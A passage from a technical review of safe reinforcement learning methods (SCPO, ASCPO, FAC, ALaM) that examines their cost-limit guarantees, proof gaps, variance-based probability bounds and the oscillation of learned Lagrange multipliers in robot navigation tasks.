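The linear and quadratic approximations can be wrong over the length of a full step, so a line search follows. The algorithm checks the proposed policy against the recorded data. If the policy fails, it multiplies the step by 0.8 and tries again, up to 100 times. A policy passes if it meets three conditions:

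- Its KL divergence from the current policy is at most $\delta$.
- Its predicted cost exceeds that of the current policy by at most $\max(-c, 0)$.
- Its predicted reward is no lower than the current policy's. This condition does not apply after a recovery step.

When $c$ is negative, the cost condition is the original constraint, so the cost may rise by at most the remaining slack. When $c$ is positive, the original constraint would require the cost to fall by at least $c$, but the line search requires only that it not rise. Zhao and colleagues describe this relaxation as a last resort, but their pseudocode applies it from the first attempt. The CPO code in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, also uses this cost condition.

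Without it, the algorithm could get stuck. A policy far above the limit needs many updates to come back down, so if each update had to reach the limit, none would be accepted.

The reward condition can still block progress. At $c = 0.18$ in the example, some step within the trust region meets the constraint, so the algorithm doesn't use the recovery step. But the best such step lowers the predicted reward by about 0.04, and shorter versions of it also lower the reward, though by less. The line search therefore rejects them all, and the policy presumably stays the same until new episodes change the estimates. OmniSafe's CPO code waives the reward condition in some cases. Waiving it for every policy with positive $c$ would remove the problem.

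### Proposition 1: the limit on cost

If $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the exact problem, then $J_D(\pi_{k+1}) \le w$ (Proposition 1 in the SCPO paper). This follows directly from the cost constraint, because its left side is an upper bound on $J_D(\pi_{k+1})$ and the constraint keeps that bound at or below $w$.

The proposition holds even if the old policy violates the limit, but it requires the problem to have a solution and assumes exact values of $J_D(\pi_k)$, the advantages and $\epsilon_D$. It also needs the previous section's conditions on the time step and the direction of the KL divergence. None of this holds exactly in training, where the algorithm estimates everything from a few hundred episodes at most and solves a simplified problem. When $c$ is positive, the line search doesn't check the constraint that the proposition relies on.

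The abstract of the journal version by Zhao and colleagues says that SCPO guarantees constraint satisfaction "in expectation" and that "the worst-case safety violation is bounded". These claims are compatible only if "worst case" is read narrowly. The bound holds for any policy that the update could choose, but it limits only the average, over episodes, of each episode's highest single-step cost. A policy with rare but severe violations, like Policy B earlier, can therefore still satisfy the bound.

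The group's project page at Carnegie Mellon University, *State-wise Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, states the guarantee more carefully, crediting SCPO with "state-wise expected safety satisfaction" and describing its successor, ASCPO, as a further development towards worst-case safety. In the SCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues recommend adding an explicit safety monitor, such as a cap on the control signals, before using the policies in a safety-critical application. This is sensible advice because the bound does not cover the worst episode.

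### Proposition 2: the limit on lost reward

An update can also reduce the reward, since the algorithm maximizes a prediction. Proposition 2 bounds the loss:

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average reward advantage over the old one.

The inequality from which Zhao and colleagues derive this gives a weaker result. Written out, it is

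$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi(\hat{s},a)\big] - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[\hat{s}]\big]}\,.$$

If the average advantage is at least zero and the divergence is at most $\delta$, the right-hand side is at least

$$-\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}} = -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

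The denominator should be squared, as it is in CPO's version. OmniSafe's *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* also gives a bound with a squared denominator, for a variant of CPO that projects each update onto the set of policies within the budget. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.02$, the possible loss is $1{,}980\,\epsilon$ instead of the printed $19.8\,\epsilon$. A policy in the experiments earns about 2.6 per episode. The printed bound rules out losing that much if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.13, but with the squared denominator $\epsilon$ must be below about 0.0013.

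The printed formula may nevertheless be right, for a reason that the paper does not give. In SCPO's problem, $\delta$ limits the sum of the divergences over an episode. The comparison of whole episodes that repaired the cost bound in the previous section works here too. It shows that the two policies' state distributions differ by a total variation of at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ at any step $t$. Using the old policy's states therefore causes an error of at most $2\epsilon\gamma^t\sqrt{\delta/2}$ at that step. There is no error at step 0, because both policies start from the same states. Adding up the rest gives

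$$2\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}\,\big(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^H\big) \le \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the printed bound. As before, the argument needs the divergence from the old policy to the new one, and the time step has to be part of the state. If the code limits the average divergence per step instead, as TRPO and CPO do, this argument no longer supports the printed formula.

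Either version also requires the old policy to satisfy the cost constraint, a condition missing from Proposition 2. The derivation above assumed that the new policy's average advantage is at least zero. That is true if the old policy is one of the candidates, because its average advantage over itself is zero and the algorithm picks the best candidate. If the old policy breaks the limit, it is not a candidate, and the best remaining policy may have a lower predicted reward. In the last row of the table, the predicted reward falls by 0.12 even though the problem has a solution. The bound doesn't cover losses like this, which result from bringing the policy back within the limit.

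Zhao and colleagues miss this because their proof restates the update without the cost constraint. The proof for CPO has the same gap, since Achiam and colleagues prove their bound for an update with only a trust region and then say that it also applies to CPO. OmniSafe's documentation treats updates from constraint-violating policies separately, and the quantities it defines for that case include the size of the violation.

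### A limit of zero

The SCPO experiments set $w = 0$ and use non-negative costs, so a policy meets the limit only if it practically never violates the rule.

The exact problem is even more restrictive, because it has no solution unless the current policy already has $J_D = 0$. The left side of the cost constraint is an upper bound on the new policy's $J_D$, so it has to be exactly zero. If $\epsilon_D$ were positive, the left side would be above zero, because Pinsker's inequality is strict for any two different distributions and the allowance would therefore be larger than the actual error. So $\epsilon_D$ has to be zero, which means that the new policy's average cost advantage is zero in every state. By the identity that opened the previous section, the new policy then has the same $J_D$ as the old one, so the old policy's $J_D$ must also be zero.

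No training run in the paper reached zero cost. Even in the final round, SCPO's average cost per episode was above zero in all 14 tasks. Zero cost may also be impossible for the policy networks, because a policy with normally distributed actions has a positive probability of entering any hazard zone that the robot could physically reach in time.

Zhao and colleagues write that the problem "sometimes" becomes infeasible because of approximation errors. At $w = 0$, it is infeasible at every policy that can violate the rule, even with perfect estimates. Proposition 1 therefore did not apply to the updates in these runs. Proposition 2 did not apply either, because the old policy always broke the limit.

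The simplified problem can still have a solution, because a linear prediction can reach zero even when the true cost can't. Suppose $J_D(\pi_k)$ is 0.03, the allowance is negligible and the trust region permits a predicted reduction of 0.05. The algorithm picks the step with the most reward whose predicted cost is zero or less. The true cost may fall to 0.02, for example, and the next update aims for zero again. If the trust region permits a predicted reduction of only 0.02, the algorithm takes the recovery step.

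With $w = 0$, $c$ can never be negative, so $\max(-c, 0)$ is always zero and the line search accepts any step that doesn't raise the predicted cost. In these experiments, SCPO therefore worked as a method for lowering the expected maximum cost while collecting what reward it could. Neither proposition predicts how low the costs got. Testing Proposition 1 would require a positive limit and a starting policy that already satisfies it, so that one could count how often later policies exceed the limit.

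### Why most value targets are zero

To estimate the cost gradient $b$, the algorithm needs a good value network for the increments. Its training target at each step is the sum of the increments from that step to the end of the episode, which equals $C_{\max} - M_t$. In the six-step episode used earlier to introduce the increments, the targets are

| Step $t$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
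| Cost $C_t$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Target for future increments | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Target for future total cost | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The increment targets fall in steps and stay at zero once the episode has reached its maximum. In an episode with no violation, they are all zero. Suppose a robot runs ten 100-step episodes and violates the rule in one of them, reaching the maximum halfway through. Only about 50 of the 1,000 targets are then above zero, and the share shrinks as the policy gets safer. A network that predicts almost zero everywhere fits these data quite well but gives the algorithm hardly any information about which actions are dangerous.

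Zhao and colleagues therefore discard zero targets at random until there are as many zeros as non-zeros. They tested this on Drone-3DHazard-8, in which a simulated quadrotor flies to a floating goal past eight spherical hazards. With subsampling, SCPO earned more reward than without it and had lower costs, which came close to zero. They also tried repeating the non-zero targets, but the results were not promising.

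Subsampling the zeros makes the network overestimate the danger, unless the training gives the remaining zeros extra weight, which the paper does not mention. In the example above, the algorithm would keep about one zero in 19. If one in ten episodes from a state leads to a violation with a cost of 1, the correct value for that state is 0.1. Among 190 visits to the state, 19 have a target of 1 and 171 have a target of 0. After subsampling, only 9 of the zeros remain, and the average target is $19/28 \approx 0.68$, almost seven times the correct value.

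This also changes the advantages. By the same calculation, a state with a correct value of 0.01 gets a value of about 0.16. Moving from that state to the more dangerous one should have a cost advantage of 0.09, but the network's values give 0.52. The violation itself should have a cost advantage of 0.9 but gets 0.32. The update therefore puts more emphasis on staying away from hazards and less on avoiding the final step into them. Subsampling might help partly because it makes the policy more cautious, and not only because it improves the fit.

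Repeating non-zero targets didn't help, which also suggests that balance is not the whole explanation. Repetition produces the same mix as discarding zeros, so if balance were enough, both should help. The difference could come from how often the network sees each example, but a single ablation on one task isn't enough to tell.

Part of SCPO's advantage over the rival methods could come from subsampling its training data, because the paper reports no run of a rival method with subsampling. Zhao and colleagues argue that subsampling would not help those methods, because a target for total cost becomes zero only after the last cost of the episode. This holds in the six-step example, where none of the total-cost targets is zero. But when a robot crosses a single hazard zone, the deepest point of the crossing and its last costly step are only a few steps apart, so SCPO's targets and the total-cost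 targets become zero at almost the same time. In episodes without a violation, both are zero from the start. The imbalance should therefore be similar for both when policies are already fairly safe.

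## Limiting the probability of a violation

As Zhao and colleagues state it, SCPO's guarantee holds only in expectation, so it doesn't distinguish a robot that intrudes by 0.5 cm in every episode from one that follows Policy B from earlier and intrudes by 5 cm in one episode out of ten. The variance of the maximum state-wise cost is 0 for the first robot and 2.25 for the second. Absolute state-wise constrained policy optimization (ASCPO), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024 as SCPO's successor, includes this variance in its constraint.

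### Mean plus k times the variance

If $\mathcal{V}_D(\pi)$ is the variance of the maximum state-wise cost under policy $\pi$, ASCPO requires

$$J_D(\pi) + k\,\mathcal{V}_D(\pi) \le w .$$

The designer chooses $k \ge 0$, and $k = 0$ gives SCPO's limit. With $k = 1$, the left side is 0.5 for the first robot and 2.75 for the second.

Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, turns this into a statement about probability. (The ASCPO paper credits it to Selberg.) Let $X$ be the maximum cost, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $X - \mu \ge a$ for some $a > 0$, then $(X-\mu+u)^2 \ge (a+u)^2$ for every $u \ge 0$. Markov's inequality therefore gives

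$$P(X - \mu \ge a) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu+u)^2]}{(a+u)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(a+u)^2} .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $u = \sigma^2/a$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+a^2)$. Setting $a = k\sigma^2$ gives

$$P(X \le \mu + k\sigma^2) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{k^2\sigma^2+1} .$$

This confidence depends on the policy's variance, which changes during training. Zhao and colleagues replace that variance with $\psi$, the smallest variance of any policy under consideration, so the confidence becomes $1 - 1/(k^2\psi+1)$ for all these policies.

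For the robot with the rare 5 cm intrusion, 95% confidence requires $k^2\sigma^2 = 19$, so $k$ is about 2.9 and the bound is $0.5 + 2.9 \times 2.25 \approx 7.0$ cm. This bound is true but useless to the designer, because the robot never goes deeper than 5 cm. No valid 95% bound could be below 5 cm here, and the extra 2 cm comes from using only the mean and the variance. The constraint also rejects this policy at a limit of 6 cm, even though the robot never exceeds that limit.

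Cantelli's inequality itself cannot be tightened. With $k = 2$, the bound is exactly 5 cm, and the inequality limits the probability of reaching it to at most 10%, which is the true probability.

### The unknown smallest variance

The confidence approaches zero as $\psi$ does. The allowance $k\sigma^2$ equals $k\sigma$ standard deviations, so it shrinks faster than the spread of the costs. With $k = 2$, it is three standard deviations when $\sigma = 1.5$ but 0.02 when $\sigma = 0.01$. At $\sigma = 0$ the cost always equals its mean, so the bound holds with certainty, yet the formula gives a confidence of zero.

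The low confidence may be accurate when the variance is small but positive. Suppose the maximum cost is 0.01 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. With $k = 7$, the value in the ASCPO experiments, the bound is about 0.0091, and 90% of episodes exceed it. They exceed it by less than 0.001, so a small variance keeps violations small without making them rare.

A designer who wants 95% confidence needs $k = \sqrt{19/\psi}$, which is 44 if $\psi$ is 0.01 and 436 if it is 0.0001. Nobody knows $\psi$ in advance, because it depends on every policy the network can represent. In a navigation task it is probably tiny, since a robot that stays far from the hazards almost never violates a constraint. Zhao and colleagues call the probability "configurable", and a large enough $k$ does bring it close to 1 for any fixed positive $\psi$, but a designer who doesn't know $\psi$ can't work out how large $k$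 must be.

The experiments bound $\psi$ from above, because it can't exceed the variance of the maximum cost under any trained policy. In the task with the point robot and eight hazard zones, ASCPO's average total cost per episode was about 0.041 in the final round. The maximum cost is at most the total, so its mean is at most 0.041. If no intrusion is deeper than 1, the variance of the maximum is at most its mean, so it is also at most 0.041. With $k = 7$, the formula then gives at most 67% confidence. In the task with the swimming robot and one hazard zone, the robot hardly ever broke the rule and the average cost rounds to 0.0000, yet the same calculation gives less than 0.3% confidence.

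Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would avoid the problem. If $J_D + \kappa\sigma \le w$, Cantelli's inequality gives a confidence of $\kappa^2/(\kappa^2+1)$ for every policy, and $\kappa = 4.36$ gives 95%. This version also doesn't depend on the unit of cost. Switching from centimetres to millimetres multiplies the mean by 10 but the variance by 100, so the same $k$ would impose a different constraint. Zhao and colleagues may have chosen the variance because it splits into parts that they could bound separately.

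ASCPO's existing constraint also supports a guarantee without $\psi$, though the paper does not derive it. The constraint implies $\sigma^2 \le (w - J_D)/k$. Putting this into Cantelli's inequality with $a = w - J_D$ gives

$$P(C_{\max} \le w) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{k\,(w - J_D)+1} .$$

A designer can estimate everything in this formula from episodes. With $k = 7$, a limit of 0.5 and an expected maximum of 0.07, the confidence is about 75%.

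However, even this formula is of no use when the limit $w$ is zero. If costs are non-negative, the mean and the variance must then both be zero, whatever $k$ is, so ASCPO's constraint is the same as SCPO's. And if every policy has a variance of at least some positive $\psi$, as the proof assumes, no policy satisfies the constraint. All the ASCPO experiments set the limit to zero, so ASCPO's lower average cost than SCPO's in 18 of 19 tasks must come from how the algorithm searches.

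### Predicting the variance of the next policy

Like SCPO, ASCPO has to predict the cost of a policy that the robot has not yet run. It reuses SCPO's bound for the mean and, for the variance, adapts a technique the same group had developed for rewards. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed training on $J(\pi) - k\mathcal{V}(\pi)$, the mean reward minus $k$ times its variance, with no safety constraint. By the same inequality, this quantity is a lower bound on an episode's reward with confidence $1 - 1/(k^2\psi+1)$. At $k = 0$, the objective of this method, APO, reduces to TRPO's. In tests on the Atari game Riverraid, a moderate $k$ worked best. Training failed to control the bad episodes when $k$ was very small and was too conservative when $k$ was very large.

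Both methods split the variance by starting state:

$$\mathcal{V}_D(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\mathrm{Var}(C_{\max}\mid s_0)\big]}_{\text{within starts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{s_0}\big(\mathbb{E}[C_{\max}\mid s_0]\big)}_{\text{between starts}} .$$

Suppose half of all episodes start in an open area, where the robot never intrudes, and half in a narrow passage, where it intrudes by 1 cm with probability 0.4. The variances for the two starts are 0 and 0.24, which average 0.12. The means are 0 and 0.4, which have a variance of 0.04. Adding the average variance to the variance of the means gives 0.16, the variance over all episodes, in which the robot intrudes by 1 cm with probability 0.2.

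For the first part, Zhao and colleagues use Sobel's 1982 result. At each step, the prediction of the final maximum changes by $D + V_D(\hat{s}') - V_D(\hat{s})$. This change averages zero from any given state, and changes at different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of the maximum is the sum of their expected variances. In the earlier two-step example, the robot enters the passage with probability 0.1 and then drives 1 cm into the hazard zone with probability 0.1. The choice at the fork contributes 0.0009 to the variance. The choice of speed has a variance of 0.09, but the robot makes it in only a tenth of episodes, so it contributes 0.009. The sum is 0.0099, which equals the variance calculated directly from the 0.01 probability that the maximum is 1 cm rather than 0.

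A new policy changes both the one-step variances and how often the robot reaches each state. The APO paper bounds the effect of the second change by a term that shrinks to zero as the policies get closer. The ASCPO paper uses a much cruder estimate, which bounds the difference between the two policies' state distributions by 2, its largest possible value, however similar the policies are. For every step of the episode, this adds twice the largest one-step variance in any state. In the two-step example, the addition is $2 \times (0.0009 + 0.09) \approx 0.18$, or 18 times the true variance, even if the policy doesn't change.

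Long episodes make this much worse. If some state has a one-step variance of 0.01 at each of a thousand steps, the addition is 20, although the variance of a cost between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. With $k = 7$, the constraint would then have no solution for any limit up to 1, and the current policy would violate it even if it were perfectly safe. Neither of the paper's theorems would apply to such a task, because Theorem 1 (the probability guarantee) requires the update to have a solution, and Theorem 2 (the reward never falls) also requires the current policy to satisfy the constraint.

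If $\alpha$ is the largest total variation between the policies in any state, the sum of the absolute differences between their state distributions after $n$ steps is at most $2n\alpha$. Using this bound wherever it is below 2 would fix the problem by making the addition vanish for identical policies.

The variance between starts is the mean of the squared values minus the square of the mean, so the proof bounds the mean of the squares from above and the square of the mean from below. If the value $V$ of a starting state can change by at most $\eta$, then $V^2$ can rise by at most $\eta(\eta + 2|V|)$. Part of $\eta$ allows for the error from using the old policy's states. Zhao and colleagues give this part the factor $H(1-H)$, which is negative for any horizon $H$ above 1 and would make the upper bound too low. Summing TRPO's error estimate over the episode gives $H(H-1)$, so the sign is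 probably a mistake.

### The practical algorithm

The implementation uses little of this theory exactly. It reuses SCPO's simplified update, recovery step and line search, and Zhao and colleagues make several further approximations:

- They replace maxima over states with averages, as mentioned earlier.
- They set by hand the bound on how much each one-step advantage can change, since estimates of it were erratic.
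- They also tune a factor that should equal 1 in theory, because other values performed better.
- The crude addition for changed state distributions drops out. It does not depend on the new policy, so it has no gradient, and the formula for the current violation omits it.

That formula also omits the factor $k$ in front of the variance terms. Suppose there is a single starting state, from which the maximum cost is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, with $w = 0.5$ and $k = 7$. Ignoring the allowance for prediction error, the left side of ASCPO's constraint exceeds the limit by $0.1 + 7 \times 0.09 - 0.5 = 0.23$. The printed formula gives −0.3, which wrongly indicates that the constraint is satisfied by a wide margin. If the code follows the formula, this error matters for positive limits. The experiments use a limit of zero, at which both versions correctly show a violation.

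ASCPO also trains its cost network differently. Since the targets for future increments never rise during an episode, the network's loss penalizes predictions that do:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \beta\sum_i \max(0,\, y_{i+1}-y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the prediction at step $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the target and $\beta$ a weight. In an ablation on four tasks, the extra term brought costs down faster. Zhao and colleagues found that it made no difference to CPO. That is plausible because CPO discounts future costs, so its targets rise as a violation approaches. SCPO's targets, on the other hand, have the same shape as ASCPO's, and the original SCPO did not use this loss. Some of ASCPO's advantage over SCPO may therefore come from a better-trained network rather than from the variance.

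The whole procedure needs less than 1% more computing resources than SCPO or CPO, according to their measurements. They also built a version called PASCPO, which replaces the constrained update with a clipped objective and an adjustable penalty weight. It runs faster but performs somewhat worse.

### The alternative of limiting the worst tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean of a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For the robot with the rare 5 cm intrusion, the mean of the worst 10% of episodes is 5 cm, and the mean of the worst 20% is 2.5 cm. If the mean of the worst 5% is at most $w$, no more than 5% of episodes can exceed $w$, since otherwise the worst 5% would all lie above it. A CVaR limit therefore implies a probability limit without using $\psi$, and it also limits the average severity of violations.

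Constraining variance also penalizes outcomes that are better than average, as well as those that are worse. A robot that intrudes by 0.5 cm in every episode satisfies ASCPO's constraint at $w = 0.5$. A second robot that intrudes by 0.5 cm in half its episodes and stays outside in the rest is never worse than the first, but with $k = 7$ it violates the constraint, because $0.25 + 7 \times 0.0625 \approx 0.69$. The mean of the worst 10% is 0.5 for both robots.

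Lowering the left side of ASCPO's constraint can even make violations more frequent. If touching a pillar costs 1 and a policy does so in a fraction $q$ of its episodes, the left side is $q + 7q(1-q)$. This peaks at about 2.29 when $q$ is 57% and falls to 1 when the robot touches a pillar in every episode. If the starting policy has $q$ above 57%, an update could therefore lower this quantity by making contact more frequent. The approximations may prevent that in practice, but a limit on CVaR would not have this problem.

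In the APO paper, Zhao and colleagues object that risk-sensitive methods rely on Lagrange multipliers and need intricate assumptions to converge, but this objection applies to particular training methods, not to CVaR itself. Their ASCPO comparison includes CVaR versions of TRPO and CPO, both of which had higher average costs than ASCPO in most tasks. The comparison is weak evidence about which measure of risk is better, because the table of settings lists no tail fraction for the CVaR versions and, at a limit of zero, a CVaR constraint on non-negative costs requires the same behaviour as all the other constraints.

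SCPO could impose a CVaR limit with a small change, which neither paper proposes. Start the running maximum at some threshold $\nu$ below $w$ instead of at 0, and apply the ordinary increment rule from the first step. The increments then add up to $\max(C_{\max} - \nu, 0)$. If SCPO keeps their expected sum at or below $\alpha(w-\nu)$, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(C_{\max} > w) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C_{\max}-\nu,0)]}{w-\nu} \;\le\; \alpha .$$

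The mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes is then also at most $w$. For $w = 0.6$, $\nu = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit on the sum would be 0.015. The earlier SCPO bound still applies, so this version needs no bound on the variance. However, a poor choice of $\nu$ makes the constraint stricter than necessary.

### The claim to be first

Zhao and colleagues call ASCPO, to their knowledge, the first policy optimization method to ensure state-wise safety with high probability without knowledge of the dynamics. They contrast it with earlier methods that need a model of the robot's dynamics, a simulator they can query, or a bound on how abruptly the dynamics change. ASCPO needs none of these, but calculating the probability of safety it ensures requires $\psi$.

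SCPO is already a counterexample if one accepts its guarantee in expectation. If the expected maximum cost is at most $0.05w$, then by Markov's inequality at most 5% of episodes exceed $w$, and this requires no knowledge of the dynamics or of $\psi$. ASCPO's approach has an advantage when small costs are routine. If a policy's maximum cost is always 0.3 and the limit is 0.6, Markov's inequality gives only 50% confidence that an episode stays within the limit, whereas the mean and the zero variance together show that every episode does.

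The APO paper also cites older work on probabilistic constraints, including a 2015 paper by Chow and colleagues on percentile risk and a 2023 paper by Chen, Subramanian and Paternain. A percentile constraint on the maximum state-wise cost is the same as ASCPO's probability limit. ASCPO therefore seems new in combining the running maximum, a variance term and trust-region updates, rather than in the kind of guarantee it provides.

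The most direct evidence for a high probability of safety comes from a test in which Zhao and colleagues ran the trained swimming robot for 50 episodes from each of five starting states. They report that ASCPO kept even the highest cost within the threshold of zero. If none of the 250 episodes contained a violation, the violation rate averaged over those five starts is probably below about 1.2%. For any single start, 50 episodes without a violation only support a rate below about 6%. Five starts are also too few to estimate the variance between starts well, because the sample could easily miss a rare dangerous layout.

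*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), the group's next publication on state-wise constraints, is about violations during training, which a guarantee for the finished policy doesn't prevent. Its first version dates from 2023, so it is not a response to the gaps in ASCPO's theory.

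## Other methods that train one policy to respect the limit

SCPO and ASCPO measure a policy's safety with one number for all starting states together. Other methods also train a single policy, but many of them judge safety separately for each state, so they have to handle states from which no policy can avoid a violation.

### Safe states and feasible states

Ma and colleagues use the example of a car that approaches an obstacle and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, it needs $20^2/(2\times5) = 40$ metres to stop. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the car hasn't hit it yet but can no longer avoid it. At 50 metres, whether the car hits the obstacle depends on when the driver brakes.

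In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026), a state is safe if it meets every constraint now. A state is feasible under a policy if that policy keeps meeting the constraints from there on with probability 1. The largest feasible set contains every state that is feasible under at least one policy. The car at 30 metres is safe but outside this set, while the car at 50 metres is inside it. Ma and colleagues use "feasible" for a weaker property, staying within the per-start budget described earlier.

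SCPO's constraint does not make this distinction. If one episode in ten starts at 30 metres and a collision has a cost of 1, no policy can bring the expected maximum cost below 0.1. With a limit of 0.05, the problem has no solution, even though a policy could avoid a collision in the other nine episodes.

### A multiplier for each state

The CMDP methods with an adjustable penalty weight use one weight $\lambda$ for the whole task. The feasible actor-critic (FAC) method of Ma and colleagues gives each state its own weight $\lambda(s) \ge 0$, which a neural network computes. If $V$ and $V_C$ are the expected discounted reward and cost from a state, the problem is

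$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[-V^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\,\big(V_C^\pi(s) - d\big)\big].$$

Training alternates between updating the policy to lower this quantity and updating the multiplier network to raise it. Updating the network increases $\lambda(s)$ where the expected cost exceeds $d$ and decreases it where the cost is below $d$. In theory, $\lambda(s)$ ends at zero in states where the cost is below $d$ and at a finite value where the cost equals $d$. It grows without limit where no policy can keep the cost within $d$, so the network also shows which states are infeasible. Ma and colleagues treat any value above 2 as infinite. In one episode, the multiplier was above 2 while the robot turned and waited for moving blocks to pass, and it was zero on the final stretch to the goal.

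FAC trains on states from all recorded experience, not just the starts of episodes. In practice, it therefore penalizes excess cost from every state the robot visits, which is stricter than the definition. The limit still applies to a total, so FAC doesn't cap the cost of any single step.

Ma and colleagues tested FAC on two Safety Gym tasks in which each unsafe step has a cost of 1. They allowed 10% of steps to be unsafe, which corresponds to a discounted total cost of 10 with $\gamma = 0.99$. They compared FAC with CPO and two methods that use a single multiplier, one based on TRPO and the other on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits updates by clipping the objective.

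| Task | Measure | FAC | CPO | TRPO with multiplier | PPO with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Unsafe steps | 6.4% | 13.2% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| | Episodes above 10%, out of 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| | Reward | 17.1 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| Car-Goal | Unsafe steps | 6.1% | 16.7% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| | Episodes above 10%, out of 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |
| | Reward | 7.5 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 11.0 |

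They conclude that constraining an average is not enough to keep individual episodes safe. That is true, but the table doesn't show that separate multipliers solve the problem. A method that holds the average at exactly 10% will exceed 10% in roughly half its episodes. FAC's average was about 6%, so a single multiplier with a lower budget might have produced similar counts.

Another difference is that FAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience, whereas the methods it was compared with learn only from fresh data. In three further tasks, where walking robots had to obey a speed limit, FAC earned the highest reward of all the methods. Its stricter constraint can't explain this, because a stricter constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward if every start is feasible, as it presumably is for a robot that can stand still.

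### Why the multipliers oscillate

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that FAC's training oscillates. A model of a single state shows why. Let $x$ be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and suppose that each extra unit of cost brings one unit of reward. The quantity to minimize over $x$ and maximize over $\lambda$ is $-x + \lambda x$, and small gradient steps follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 - \lambda, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -x .$$

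This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The correct solution is $x = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, but the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as $x$ is positive. By the time the violation is gone, $\lambda$ is too large. The policy is then overcautious until $\lambda$ has fallen too far, and the cycle repeats.

According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), using a network to represent the multiplier $\lambda(s)$ makes this worse. The network generalizes, so a penalty meant for a hazard can spread to the safe states around it. Once the policy avoids the hazard, the training data contain fewer visits to it, and the network may lose the penalty that kept the robot away. A gradient step on the network's weights also doesn't change $\lambda(s)$ by the intended amount. For example,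 if the network were $\lambda = w^2$, the change in $\lambda$ would be proportional to $\lambda$, so a multiplier near zero would barely increase after a violation.

Their method, ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty with weight $\rho$ to the objective. In the one-state model, the first equation becomes $dx/dt = 1 - \lambda - \rho x$, which gives

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -x - \rho\,\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

The new term acts like friction, so the oscillation dies out. ALaM also changes how the multiplier network learns. It first computes the value that each multiplier should have after the update,

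$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(\lambda(s) + \rho\,N(s),\, 0\big),$$

and then fits the network to these targets by ordinary regression. $N(s)$ is the expected discounted number of future steps that break the rule. While violations remain large, the algorithm raises $\rho$ by 1% at a time, up to a maximum of 5.

Since $N(s)$ is never negative, the targets could never fall if the limit were zero, which is the problem described earlier for CMDPs with a budget of zero. Zhang and colleagues relax the limit to 0.1 in their experiments, which they say prevents overly cautious policies. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this allows a 10% chance of a single violation at the current step. It also allows a guaranteed violation 230 or more steps ahead, although states closer to that violation would exceed the limit.

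They prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that any limit of the sequence of policies is optimal. The proof assumes that each update solves its subproblem exactly, that the reward is concave in the policy, and that $N$ is convex in the policy. Convexity fails whenever an obstacle lies straight ahead, because steering left and steering right can both give $N = 0$, and convexity would then require their average, driving straight on, to be safe too. So the theorem doesn't cover the obstacle courses in the experiments.

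Those experiments cover eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five random seeds each. All the multiplier methods use SAC, which removes one weakness of the earlier comparison. A single multiplier and FAC's network both oscillated heavily. Two existing methods for stabilizing a single multiplier reduced the oscillation but often lowered reward. After normalization across tasks, ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the regression with ordinary gradient ascent, the oscillations grew, so the quadratic penalty doesn't explain all of the improvement.

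ALaM's learned multipliers also make physical sense. As the robot's speed rises, they grow around an obstacle, because the robot needs more room to brake, and fall inside it, because a faster robot leaves sooner. By contrast, FAC's network assigned high risk almost everywhere at high speed. The comparison does not include SCPO.

### Learning the largest violation ahead

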